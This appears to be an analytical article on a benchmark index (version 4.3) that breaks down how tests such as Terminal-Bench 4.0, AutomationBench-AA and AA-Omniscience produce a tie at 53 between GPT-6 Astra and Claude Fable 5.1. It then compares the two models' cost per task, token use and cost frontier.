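| Agents (30%) | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Yes |
| | GDPval-AA v2 | 10% | No |
| | AutomationBench-AA (new) | 5% | Yes |
| Coding (20%) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (new) | 10% | No |
| | SciCode | 10% | No |
| General (30%) | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | Yes |
| | AA-Omniscience, avoiding hallucination | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | 10% | No |
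| | AA-LCR v1.1 | 5% | No |
| Scientific Reasoning (20%) | Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | No |
| | CritPt | 10% | Yes |

With the two replacements, Artificial Analysis wanted harder coding tasks and a wider range of office workflows.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute develop Terminal-Bench with open-source contributors. A terminal is a text window where people control a computer by typing commands, and a lot of programming and server work happens there. The tasks that Artificial Analysis lists for an older edition include modernizing a program in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and setting up a web server for code.

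When the Terminal-Bench team introduced version 3.0, it wrote that many of the tasks in version 2.1 had become saturated, meaning that the best models solved nearly all of them. The best result on the 74 tasks in version 3.0 was 34.4%, from Sol in Codex. The team now publishes numbered releases and keeps adding and improving tasks.

Version 4.0 has 66 tasks covering software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. The developers also adjusted how much time and computing power each task allows, and improved the instructions and checks.

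The harness never shortens or summarizes the history during an attempt, so the model always has a full record of what it has done. When the model finishes, the task's tests run in a separate container, an isolated environment the model has had no access to. Every test has to pass, so a program that does nine out of ten things correctly gets no credit.

Astra scored 59.1%, Fable 5.1 52.0%, Opus 5 49.0% and Sol 39.9%. With three runs of each task, that means 117 successes out of 198 for Astra, 103 for Fable 5.1, 97 for Opus 5 and 79 for Sol.

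Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 therefore amounts to 14 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about five percentage points, so a seven-point lead could be partly luck. Astra's 19-point lead over Sol is far too large to attribute to luck. OpenAI's own tests also showed a gap of about 20 points between its two models.

Fable 5.1's drop from 91.4% to 52.0% may not be entirely due to harder tasks, because Artificial Analysis also changed the test conditions. It had run Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a harness called Terminus 2, with at most 250 rounds and at least two hours for each of the 89 tasks. The new harness, mini-swe-agent, allows twice as many steps but uses the time limits that the Terminal-Bench developers set for each task. Artificial Analysis describes it as minimal and model-agnostic, meaning it isn't built around one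 developer's models. But a change of harness or time limit can still help one model more than another, and the published scores don't separate this effect from that of the new tasks.

The grading wasn't final either. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists a later version, 4.1, with the same 66 tasks but updated verifiers, the programs that check the results. This suggests that some checks in version 4.0 needed fixing, though we can't tell from this which model they favored, if any.

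### AutomationBench-AA

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. A customer might use the software to copy each new sales contact from one program to another automatically. In the test, a model has to do this kind of work itself.

Artificial Analysis uses 657 tasks that Zapier keeps private. They come from finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support, and take place in simulated versions of products such as Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Jira. The model uses each application's API instead of clicking through screens, so it has to find out which requests the application accepts and then send the right ones. It has one attempt at each task and at most 50 turns.

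A program then checks the state of the simulated applications to see which objectives the model met and whether it broke a guardrail. No language model takes part in the grading, so the model being tested cannot raise its score by writing a confident summary.

Suppose, to invent an example, that a salesperson is leaving and her manager asks the model to hand her work over to a colleague. The task has four objectives:

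- Her open deals in Salesforce belong to the colleague.
- The team's Google Sheet lists the change.
- The colleague has an email with the customers' names.
- The sales channel in Slack has a notice about the handover.

There is also one guardrail. Her closed deals must stay in her name, because her commission depends on them.

A model that does everything except post the Slack notice gets 75% of the credit, but one that meets all four objectives and also reassigns the closed deals gets none. The harsher penalty is reasonable because a missing notice is easy to add later, while a wrong entry in the sales records could go unnoticed until somebody is paid the wrong amount.

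Artificial Analysis averages these task scores and uses the result in the index. It also publishes a stricter figure, the share of tasks on which the model met every objective and broke no guardrail. Both models in the example would score zero on that measure.

Astra had the highest score at 68.5%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 at 66.7%. GLM-5.3 scored 62.2% and Sol about 60%. By the stricter measure, Astra fully completed 41.6% of the tasks (273), compared with 32.1% (211) for Fable 5.1 and 28.3% for Opus 5. This lead is much too large to be explained by chance, unlike the lead on Terminal-Bench, because this test has ten times as many tasks.

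Astra completed 41.6% of the tasks, which earned it 41.6 of its 68.5 points. The other 26.9 points were partial credit on the remaining 58.4% of the tasks, where it earned 46% of the credit on average, including the zeros for broken guardrails. The 41.6% is probably the more useful figure for a company that wants to leave such work to Astra unsupervised.

OpenAI's launch post gave Astra 41.4% on AutomationBench, well below the 68.5% but almost the same as the stricter figure. Zapier's original scoring probably gives no partial credit. Artificial Analysis says it added "AA" to the name because its own version gives partial credit.

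Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 had also been among the best models on τ³-Banking, with Fable 5.1 a few points behind them. Their good results on the new test make it less likely that the unusual ranking on the old one was noise. The two tests are still quite different, because τ³-Banking required a conversation with a simulated customer and no evaluation in version 4.3 does.

### How the gap closed

All the evaluations that stayed in the index kept their weights, so the change in Astra's position relative to Fable 5.1 should come almost entirely from the two replacements. If "lead" means Astra's score minus Fable 5.1's, then

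change in Astra's index lead = 0.10 × (lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 − lead on Terminal-Bench 2.1) + 0.05 × (lead on AutomationBench-AA − lead on τ³-Banking)

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra led by 7.1 percentage points. On the old edition it was behind. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark* has Fable 5.1 in first place with 91.4% and Astra's best result, at high effort, at 89.9%. Astra at max was therefore at least 1.5 points behind Fable 5.1. The change of edition was worth at least

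0.10 × (7.1 + 1.5) = 0.86 points

The other replacement allows only an estimate. Fable 5.1 scored 47% on τ³-Banking. The third-best score in Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* is 50.5%, and Astra is not in the top three, so its lead over Fable 5.1 was at most 3.5 points. On AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis named Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3 as the models behind Astra. If Fable 5.1 scored below GLM-5.3, Astra led it by at least 6.3 points. The second replacement then added at least

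0.05 × (6.3 − 3.5) = 0.14 points

Together, the two replacements moved Astra about one index point closer to Fable 5.1, and possibly more. For example, the total shift would be 1.2 points if Astra had also scored 47% on τ³-Banking. Most of the change came from Terminal-Bench.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of the scores on version 4.2, for which Artificial Analysis announced only the order. Fable 5.1 lost 3.9 points through the harder Terminal-Bench and regained perhaps half a point through AutomationBench-AA, so it must have scored about 56 or 57 before. Astra lost at most 3.1 points and gained at least 0.9, so its earlier score was about 55 or a little lower. A two-point gap on version 4.2 would fit these estimates.

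The published scores are whole numbers, so a shift of little more than one point can close a two-point gap. Suppose the exact scores on version 4.2 were 56.6 for Fable 5.1 and 55.1 for Astra. They would appear as 57 and 55, although the real difference was only 1.5. A shift of 1.2 points would then leave Fable 5.1 ahead by 0.3, and both scores could round to the same number.

Fable 5.1's exact score probably remained slightly above Astra's. Artificial Analysis placed Fable 5.1 on the cost frontier at max effort, although Astra cost less than half as much per task. A more expensive model belongs on that frontier only if it scores higher than every cheaper one.

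The new handling of page images in GDP.pdf makes the calculation less certain. Astra lost about 0.2 index points on GDP.pdf between September 4 and September 9, and Fable 5.1 may have lost a different amount.

Sol provides a check on the method. Astra's lead over Sol on the two new tests is worth 0.10 × 19.2 + 0.05 × 8.5, or 2.3 index points. Its overall lead over Sol grew by about 2 points, from 4 to 6. One would expect this if the two OpenAI models had been nearly level on the old tests, where Astra had less room to pull ahead.

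Fable 5.1 also had only a narrow lead on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It scored 1.5 points above Astra's best result, a difference of four attempts out of 267. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which uses the same Terminus 2 harness, reports a higher score for Astra (87.27%) than for Fable 5.1 (85.02%). With those scores in the formula, the change of edition would have made a difference of 0.5 index points instead of 0.86.

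## The other evaluations, and how both models reach 53

The four tests that Artificial Analysis added to the index in September make up 40% of version 4.3, and six older evaluations make up the other 60%. AA-Omniscience, one of the older evaluations, contributes more to Astra's lead over Sol than any of the new tests. Fable 5.1 seems to have tied with Astra mainly because of its results on AA-Briefcase and some of the older tests.

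### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience tests how well a model recalls facts and whether it declines to answer instead of guessing. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an AI agent generated the questions from academic and industry sources. The model can't search the web, so it has to answer from memory.

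The grader sorts each response into one of four groups: correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, gives 5 partial answers and declines the other 15. Its accuracy is 60%. Its hallucination rate is 20 / (20 + 5 + 15), or 50%, although it answered only 20% of the questions incorrectly.

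At max effort, Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for Sol, and its accuracy was 4 points higher. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Astra gave a wrong answer to about half of those, and declined or answered only in part on the rest.

Artificial Analysis reported how much accuracy rose but not the two scores. For illustration, the table below assumes 60% for Astra and therefore 56% for Sol. Fable 5.1's row uses the figures Artificial Analysis reported, 67.2% for accuracy and 72.6% for hallucination rate.

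| Out of 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (assumed accuracy) | 56 | 40 | 4 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (assumed accuracy) | 60 | 20 | 20 | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |

Sol almost always guessed when it didn't have the answer. Astra gave about half as many wrong answers as Sol, mostly because it declined or partly answered more questions. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Astra but also guessed more often, declining only about 7 questions in 100.

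Astra's real accuracy can't have been much higher than 60%. Artificial Analysis also publishes an AA-Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In early September, Artificial Analysis had Astra in first place at high effort with 44, followed by Fable 5.1 at max and Astra at xhigh, both with 43. Astra at max was not in the top three, so it scored 43 at most. If a is its accuracy, then

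a − 0.51 × (1 − a) ≤ 0.43

which gives an accuracy of about 63% at most. Fable 5.1 was therefore at least 4 or 5 points more accurate.

Astra did better at high effort than at max, which is a little surprising. The differences are small, but more reasoning may not help much on a test like this, since a model can't work out a fact it never learned.

All of these scores are far above those from the launch of AA-Omniscience in November 2025, when Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8 and only two other models scored above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

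### Comparing hallucination rates

The hallucination rate is useful only together with accuracy, because a model that knows very little can still get a low rate by declining nearly every question it would otherwise get wrong. The lowest rate in early September was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

The formula also makes the rate harder to compare between models that know different amounts. In the table, Fable 5.1 has 67 correct answers, 24 wrong ones and 9 others, so its rate is 24 / 33, or 72.7%. If it learned the answer to one of the questions it had declined, it would still have 24 wrong answers, but its rate would rise to 24 / 32, or 75%, and it would appear to hallucinate more.

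This also affects the Intelligence Index. The additional correct answer adds 0.10 points through accuracy, but the higher hallucination rate subtracts 0.05 × 2.3, or about 0.11 points, so the index falls slightly. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one still raises the score.

Fable 5.1 may have lost some points this way. Its predecessor, Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, which means it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly. Fable 5.1 was more accurate but also gave slightly more wrong answers, about 24%. Artificial Analysis found the two models level on the AA-Omniscience Index, but with version 4.3's weights, these differences lower Fable 5.1's Intelligence Index score by about 0.27 points.

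If Astra's accuracy was at most 63%, it gave at most about 5 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.1, even though their hallucination rates are almost 22 percentage points apart. Astra would have answered at least 19% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Astra is probably still the better choice for someone who wants a model to say so when it can't answer, but Fable 5.1 may be more useful to someone who can check its answers.

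### GDPval-AA v2

GDPval-AA v2 uses 220 public tasks that OpenAI developed with professionals from nine industries. The model must produce finished work, such as a document, spreadsheet, diagram or set of slides. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the procedure.

The setup is much like AA-Briefcase's, except that the model can also search the web and open pages, and has at most 250 turns. A turn is one message from the model and any tool calls in it, so a model that makes several calls per message needs fewer turns. If the conversation fills more than 70% of the model's context window (the amount of text it can handle at once), the harness prompts the model for a summary and clears the earlier turns.

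As in AA-Briefcase, one of three judge models then compares two submissions for the same task. The judge isn't told which models made them, and a tie counts as half a win for each. It also gets the reference files, so unlike the rubric judge in AA-Briefcase, it can check whether a number in a report matches its source. But GDPval-AA has no rubric, so the judge has to decide what matters most in each piece of work.

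On September 1, Artificial Analysis rated Fable 5.1 at 1,853 and Opus 5 at 1,824, on a scale that put human experts at 1,000. Taken literally, a lead of 853 points means the judge would prefer Fable 5.1's work to an expert's more than 99% of the time, though human clients might well choose differently.

Astra's rating was about 45 points lower than Sol's. On the conventional Elo scale, a judge would therefore prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 were 29 points apart, and their confidence intervals overlapped. Astra's drop is somewhat larger than that, so it is probably real, but it is modest. The gap may have been different on release day, because Artificial Analysis changed the scale and how it samples comparisons on September 4.

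### Did Astra stop too early?

At max effort, Astra used an average of 24 turns per task on GDPval-AA, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Artificial Analysis reported these averages right after Astra's lower rating, but it doesn't claim that Astra did worse because it stopped too early, and the averages alone can't show that.

The explanation is plausible. A model that keeps working can reread the instructions, check its calculations and fix text that runs off the edge of a slide. Astra's presentation was also weaker than Sol's on AA-Briefcase, and a last round of checks would typically improve presentation. The order of the models fits too, since Fable 5.1, Sol and Astra rank in that order by both turns used and rating.

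Still, these are only a few models from two companies, and they differ in many other ways. Astra may need fewer turns because it writes one long script where another model writes five short ones. In that case, its lower turn count would reflect efficiency, and its lower rating would have a different cause, perhaps the judges' taste in layout. The turn limit did not cause the lower rating, because Astra used only about a tenth of the 250 turns available.

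Researchers could settle the question by telling Astra to review its files before submitting them and checking whether its rating rises along with the number of turns. Comparing Astra's five effort levels would also help a little, though a higher effort level changes more than the number of turns.

The drop had little effect on the index in any case. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* gives the same conversion for this test as for AA-Briefcase, (Elo − 500) / 2000, in a description from the time when the test had a weight of 20%. If the rule still applied on version 4.3, the 45 points cost Astra

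0.10 × (45 / 2000) × 100 = 0.23 index points

Even at the 20% weight used in version 4.1.1, the same drop would have lowered Astra's score by only 0.45 points, about a quarter of the 1.7 points it lost relative to Sol outside AA-Omniscience. Halving the weight in version 4.2 raised Astra's score by only about 0.2 points, so most of its improvement on the older tests between those two versions must have another cause. The sharp cut in τ³-Banking's weight may be one.

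### Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, SciCode and AA-LCR

The remaining four evaluations make up 35% of version 4.3 and have the most missing scores. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* compares the two models' total scores, costs, speeds and results in several professional fields, but does not list the individual evaluations.

Humanity's Last Exam comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. Subject experts wrote the questions, which cover mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. According to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, each has a clear answer that is easy to verify but hard to find quickly on the internet. Of the 2,500 questions, Artificial Analysis uses the 2,158 that don't need an image. The makers tested candidate questions on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, and based their selection partly on the results. Artificial Analysis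 therefore advises against comparing those models directly with others on this test.

Fable 5.1 scored 59.1%, ahead of Fable 5's previous record of 55.5%. Astra's score is missing. In OpenAI's own tests, where the models could use tools, Astra was 7.8 points behind Fable 5.1. The gap may be different without tools, but Astra was probably still behind.

CritPt has 70 unpublished research problems from many areas of physics. Each model attempts every problem five times, for 350 attempts in total. In each attempt, the model first solves the problem and then puts its answer into a fixed code format. The answer can be a number, a formula or a Python function, and a server run by the test's developers checks it. If the answer is a function, the server runs it on test cases.

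Neither model's CritPt score from September is available. CritPt's developers later revised the problems to correct errors, typos and unclear wording, so some September results may have depended on flawed problems.

SciCode splits 80 programming problems from 16 scientific disciplines into 288 steps. For each step, the model gets a description, background notes by a scientist and the code from the beginning of the program, and has to write the next function. It gets credit for each step separately, so it can fail one and still score on others in the same problem.

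Fable 5.1 scored 62.0% on September 1. The longer time limit in effect since September 4 may have raised that score a little. Artificial Analysis says Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra on version 4.3, but doesn't say by how much.

AA-LCR has 100 questions about long documents, such as company reports, legal texts, academic papers and government consultations. Each question comes with about 100,000 tokens of text, and the model has to combine information from several documents to answer it. The version in use since September 4 corrected the answer keys for 16 questions, each worth one percentage point. Both models' scores on the corrected version are missing.

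### Astra's six points over Sol

Each evaluation's contribution to Astra's 6-point lead is the difference between Astra's and Sol's scores multiplied by the evaluation's weight. The table converts the two Elo ratings as described above, with 20 Elo points equal to one point on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Evaluation | Weight | Astra compared with Sol | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding hallucination | 5% | +41 points | +2.05 |
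| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | +19.2 points | +1.92 |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | about +90 Elo | +0.68 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | about +8.5 points | +0.43 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | +4 points | +0.40 |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | about +4 points | +0.40 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 10% | about −45 Elo | −0.23 |
| **Sum of the known differences** | **65%** | | **+5.65** |
| Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt, SciCode and AA-LCR | 35% | missing | about +0.35 (by subtraction) |
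| **Total** | **100%** | | **+6** |

The known differences add up to 5.65 points, which fits the published gap well. AA-Omniscience and Terminal-Bench 4.0 together account for more than three quarters of that total.

Avoiding hallucination has a weight of only 5%, but it made the largest difference because Astra's hallucination rate was so much lower than Sol's. If Astra had kept Sol's rate, it would have scored about 51, the same as Opus 5. Much of Astra's progress on the index therefore comes from declining questions that Sol would have guessed at. This is hard to do well, because a model that declines too often also loses correct answers, and Astra's accuracy went up. Astra's improvement on Terminal-Bench reflects a different kind of progress, which is solving harder problems.

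Astra doesn't seem to have improved much on the four evaluations with missing scores. Both totals are rounded, so the real gap between the models could be 5 to 7 points, and these four could contribute between about −0.6 and +1.4 points of it. They make up 35% of the index, so Astra scored on average between 2 points worse and 4 points better than Sol on them. It may still have gained a lot on CritPt, for example, and lost as much on SciCode.

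### Astra against Fable 5.1

The same calculation for Astra and Fable 5.1 has more gaps. In the last column, a plus sign means Astra has the advantage, and a minus sign means Fable 5.1 does.

| Evaluation | Weight | Astra | Fable 5.1 | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 5% | 51% | 72.6% | +1.08 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 59.1% | 52.0% | +0.71 |
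| GDP.pdf (scores from version 4.2) | 10% | 33.2% | 26.2% | +0.70 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 68.5% | missing | probably +0.3 or more |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | missing, at most about 63% | 67.2% | about −0.5 or a larger loss |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 10% | missing | missing | probably −0.2 or a larger loss |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | missing | missing | minus, size missing |
| SciCode | 10% | missing | 62.0% before regrading | minus, size missing |
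| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | missing | 59.1% | probably minus, size missing |
| CritPt | 10% | missing | missing | missing |
| AA-LCR | 5% | missing | missing | missing |
| **Total** | **100%** | **53** | **53** | **between −1 and +1** |

The GDPval-AA estimate assumes that Fable 5.1 was still ahead of Sol, as it was on September 1. If so, Fable 5.1 led Astra by more than 45 Elo points. The table omits Fable 5.1's September 1 ratings, 1,853 on GDPval-AA and 1,694 on AA-Briefcase, because they are on the older scales.

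Astra's four known or likely advantages add up to about 2.8 points. Avoiding hallucination is again the largest. The 0.7-point advantage on GDP.pdf may be a little too high, because Astra scored only 31% on version 4.3. If Fable 5.1's score stayed the same, the advantage would be about 0.5 points.

Since the two models tied, Fable 5.1 must have made up the same 2.8 points elsewhere, give or take a point for rounding. Its higher accuracy on AA-Omniscience and its likely lead on GDPval-AA account for at least 0.7 points. The other 2.1 must come from larger leads on these two, or from AA-Briefcase, SciCode, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt and AA-LCR.

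Those five evaluations make up half of the index, so Fable 5.1 didn't need to be far ahead on any of them. For example, a lead of 75 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, 8 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam and 7 on SciCode would be worth

0.56 + 0.80 + 0.70 = 2.06 points

These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how the other model's moderate leads on heavily weighted tests can cancel out Astra's much larger lead on hallucination.

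Artificial Analysis also combines many of the same evaluations into separate scores for professional fields. On version 4.3.2, Artificial Analysis had Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra, both at max effort, in all four of the fields it listed:

| Field | Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 55 | 56 |
| Strategy and operations | 57 | 60 |
| Law | 59 | 60 |
| Health and medicine | 52 | 58 |

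None of these scores includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Astra did better. The strategy and operations score is the most informative about the missing figures. It combines AA-Omniscience, GDP.pdf, AutomationBench-AA, AA-Briefcase, GDPval-AA and AA-LCR. Astra was ahead on GDP.pdf and AutomationBench-AA and at least close on AA-Omniscience, so Fable 5.1's 3-point lead must come largely from AA-Briefcase, GDPval-AA or AA-LCR. The 6-point lead in health and medicine is less useful for explaining the tie, because that score also includes a medical records test that isn't part of the Intelligence Index.

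## Cost, token use and speed

Fable 5.1 cost more than twice as much as Astra to reach the same 53 points. On version 4.3, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task at $3.26 for Astra and $7.63 for Fable 5.1, both at max effort. The two models have almost the same list prices, so the difference comes mainly from how much text each one reads and writes. Astra generated about 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable 5.1 about 78,000.

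### Prices per token

Besides the prices for input and output tokens, two prices apply to the cache, where a provider keeps text that a program is likely to send again. Storing text (a cache write) costs a little more than ordinary input, but each later use of it (a cache read) costs much less.

| Price per million tokens | Input | Cache write | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $12.50 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
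| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $5.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $0.25 | $50.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $12.50 | $1.00 | $50.00 |

Astra costs 2.5 times as much as Sol in every column. Sol's prices are promotional and OpenAI guarantees them only until November 21, so the gap may be smaller after that.

Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a price list that took effect on August 31, confirms that Fable 5.1 is priced the same as Fable 5, except that cache reads cost 75% less. A cache write costs $12.50 for five minutes of storage or $20 for an hour.

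Very long prompts are cheaper with Fable 5.1 than with Astra. When a prompt to Astra exceeds 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cache prices for the whole request and raises the output price by half. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists no such surcharge, so a prompt of 900,000 tokens costs the same per token as one of 9,000.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a blended price per million tokens, which assumes seven cache reads and two ordinary input tokens for every output token. It is $7.70 for Astra and about $7.18 for Fable 5.1, or 7% less. The difference in what the models cost to use may not be the same, because the blended price assumes that every model uses tokens in the same proportions and leaves out how many tokens a model needs to finish a job.

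### How Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task

Cost per task does include the number of tokens. For each evaluation, Artificial Analysis multiplies the tokens of each kind by their prices, adds up the results and divides by the number of tasks. It then averages the evaluations with the same weights as in the Intelligence Index:

cost per task = w₁(C₁ / n₁) + w₂(C₂ / n₂) + … + wₘ(Cₘ / nₘ)

Here C is the cost of running an evaluation, n is its number of tasks and w is its weight. For example, each AA-LCR question comes with about 100,000 tokens of documents, which cost about $1.00 at Astra's ordinary input price. AA-LCR has a weight of 5%, so this dollar adds five cents to the cost per task. An extra dollar on each AA-Briefcase task would add 15 cents.

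The token counts come from the providers. Artificial Analysis splits the input into cached and uncached tokens using live measurements of how often each model's requests typically hit the cache, rather than the rate in the test run itself. The $3.26 is therefore an estimate of what a customer would normally pay, and the test run may have cost somewhat more or less.

A full run of the index cost $5,324 with Astra and $13,129 with Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5* and its matching page on Fable 5.1. Astra generated 60 million output tokens in that run. The index has more than 10,000 attempts, so the unweighted average would be less than 6,000 tokens per attempt, compared with the weighted average of 27,000. Most of the attempts are short, since AA-Omniscience alone has 6,000 questions. AA-Briefcase has only 91 tasks, but they are long and have the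 same total weight as those 6,000 questions.

### What the money pays for

The published figures allow a rough split between output and everything else. The 27,000 output tokens are a weighted average too. If Artificial Analysis weights them in the same way as the costs, Astra's output cost

27,000 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $1.35 per task

which leaves $1.91, or 59% of the $3.26, for input and the cache. The same calculation for Fable 5.1 gives

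78,000 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $3.90 per task

and leaves $3.73, a little less than half of its $7.63.

Both splits are approximate. If some of Astra's prompts went over 272,000 tokens, its output cost more than $1.35, though the published definition of cost per task doesn't mention the surcharge for long prompts. Some of Fable 5.1's output came from the fallback models, which have half the list price. If their share was still about 4%, the $3.90 would fall by only about eight cents.

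Both models used most of their output tokens for reasoning. Astra used 17,000 of its 27,000 tokens this way, which cost $0.85, and Fable 5.1 used 47,000 of its 78,000, which cost $2.35. The rest went into answers, files and commands.

Input costs a lot in total, even though it is priced at a fifth as much per token as output, because the model has no memory between requests. In a task with many turns, the harness resends the whole conversation with each request, including every earlier command and its result.

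GDPval-AA shows how quickly this adds up. Astra took 24 turns per task on that test and Fable 5.1 took 60. Suppose, for illustration, that each turn adds 3,000 tokens to the conversation, and that the cache always works:

| | Astra, 24 turns | Fable 5.1, 60 turns |
|---|---|---|
| New text (cache writes) | 72,000 tokens, $0.90 | 180,000 tokens, $2.25 |
| Repeated text (cache reads) | 828,000 tokens, $0.83 | 5,310,000 tokens, $1.33 |
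| Total input cost | $1.73 | $3.58 |

Fable 5.1 takes two and a half times as many turns as Astra, so it rereads more than six times as much text. The lower price of cache reads offsets much, but not all, of the added cost, and it doesn't reduce the cost of new text. If both models took 24 turns, Fable 5.1's input would cost $1.11, compared with $1.73 for Astra.

The totals in the example are close to the models' input costs in the index, $1.91 and $3.73. This is partly luck, because the index mixes single questions with tasks of up to 500 turns, and neither the size of the turns nor the share of cached text is public.

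The results on version 4.1.1 give better evidence of how much Fable 5.1 rereads. Artificial Analysis estimated that the price cut saved about $1.40 per task there. The cut was $0.75 per million tokens, so Fable 5.1 must have read about 1.9 million tokens per task from the cache. It still cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 ($3.76 against $3.14) because it generated about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Without the cut, it would have cost about $5.16.

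### Astra against Sol

Astra's prices are 2.5 times Sol's, but it cost only about 60% more per task on version 4.3, which implies that Sol cost about $2.04 per task.

Since all four prices rose by the same factor, it is easy to separate the effect of the prices from that of the tokens. At Sol's prices, Astra's tokens would have cost $3.26 / 2.5, or about $1.30. That is 36% less than Sol's own $2.04. OpenAI made each token 150% more expensive, Astra got by with about a third less of them by value, and the result is

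2.5 × 0.64 = 1.6

Astra scored 6 points higher than Sol, but a task still costs the customer 60% more. Whether the improvement is worth the extra money depends on the work, and Sol remains the cheaper model for tasks it already does well.

### From $1.67 to $3.26

Artificial Analysis had put Astra's cost per task at $1.67 on version 4.1.1. The figure nearly doubled within four days, although neither the model nor its prices had changed.

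The new tests cost more to run. AA-Briefcase, which has long runs, and GDP.pdf, which averages 46 pages per task, together make up a quarter of the weight, while GPQA Diamond, whose multiple-choice questions were cheap to run, was removed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 also allows twice as many steps as the old edition.

Artificial Analysis doesn't break the increase down by evaluation. If the other evaluations still cost $1.67 on average, AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf would have to cost about $8 per task to bring the total to $3.26. Their true cost is probably lower, since Terminal-Bench has likely become more expensive too.

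Fable 5.1's cost also doubled, from $3.76 to $7.63. Astra cost 44% as much as Fable 5.1 before the index changed and 43% after. The changes brought the two models' scores level but hardly affected their relative cost.

A cost per task, like a score, should be given with its version number. For example, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* puts Astra's cost per task at $6.24 on version 5.

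### The cost frontier

Artificial Analysis plots every model's index score against its cost per task. A model is on the cost frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, if every cheaper model scores lower. Someone who cares only about score and cost would have no reason to pick a model that isn't on the frontier.

Each effort level counts as a separate model. The table shows both models at all five levels on version 4.3.2, where the costs at low and max are the same for Astra as on version 4.3:

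| Effort level | Astra: score | Cost per task | Output tokens | Fable 5.1: score | Cost per task | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 46 | $0.82 | 4,000 | 47 | $2.37 | 22,000 |
| medium | 50 | $1.54 | 10,000 | 49 | $2.98 | 28,000 |
| high | 51 | $1.73 | 12,000 | 51 | $3.91 | 38,000 |
| xhigh | 52 | $2.31 | 17,000 | 53 | $5.98 | 61,000 |
| max | 53 | $3.26 | 27,000 | 53 | $7.63 | 78,000 |

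All five of Astra's levels were on the cost frontier on version 4.3. Two much cheaper models with lower scores were also on it, GLM-5.3-Flash with 42 points at $0.25 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro with 26 points. Fable 5.1 was on it at xhigh and at max, so its exact scores at those levels must have been slightly higher than Astra's. At max, Fable 5.1 cost $4.37 more per task than Astra for the same rounded score.

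Astra was much cheaper than Fable 5.1, but the usual comparison, in which it costs about 40% as much, slightly overstates the difference. Fable 5.1 also scored 53 at xhigh effort, where it cost $5.98, and Astra's $3.26 is 55% of that. At high effort, where both models scored 51, Astra cost 44% as much. Astra was also cheaper when each model worked inside its own company's coding product.

Astra's first step up in effort, from low to medium, gives the best value, adding 4 points for $0.72. Going from xhigh to max adds about one point for $0.95 and uses 10,000 more output tokens. The gain may be well below one point, because Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* still listed xhigh at 53 on September 9. Medium, the default, costs less than half as much as max and is probably the better setting for most work, unless a mistake would be serious.

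Output also makes up a smaller share of the cost at lower effort, because the model still has to process the documents and the conversation, however little it reasons about them. At low effort, Astra's 4,000 output tokens cost about $0.20, a quarter of the $0.82 total.

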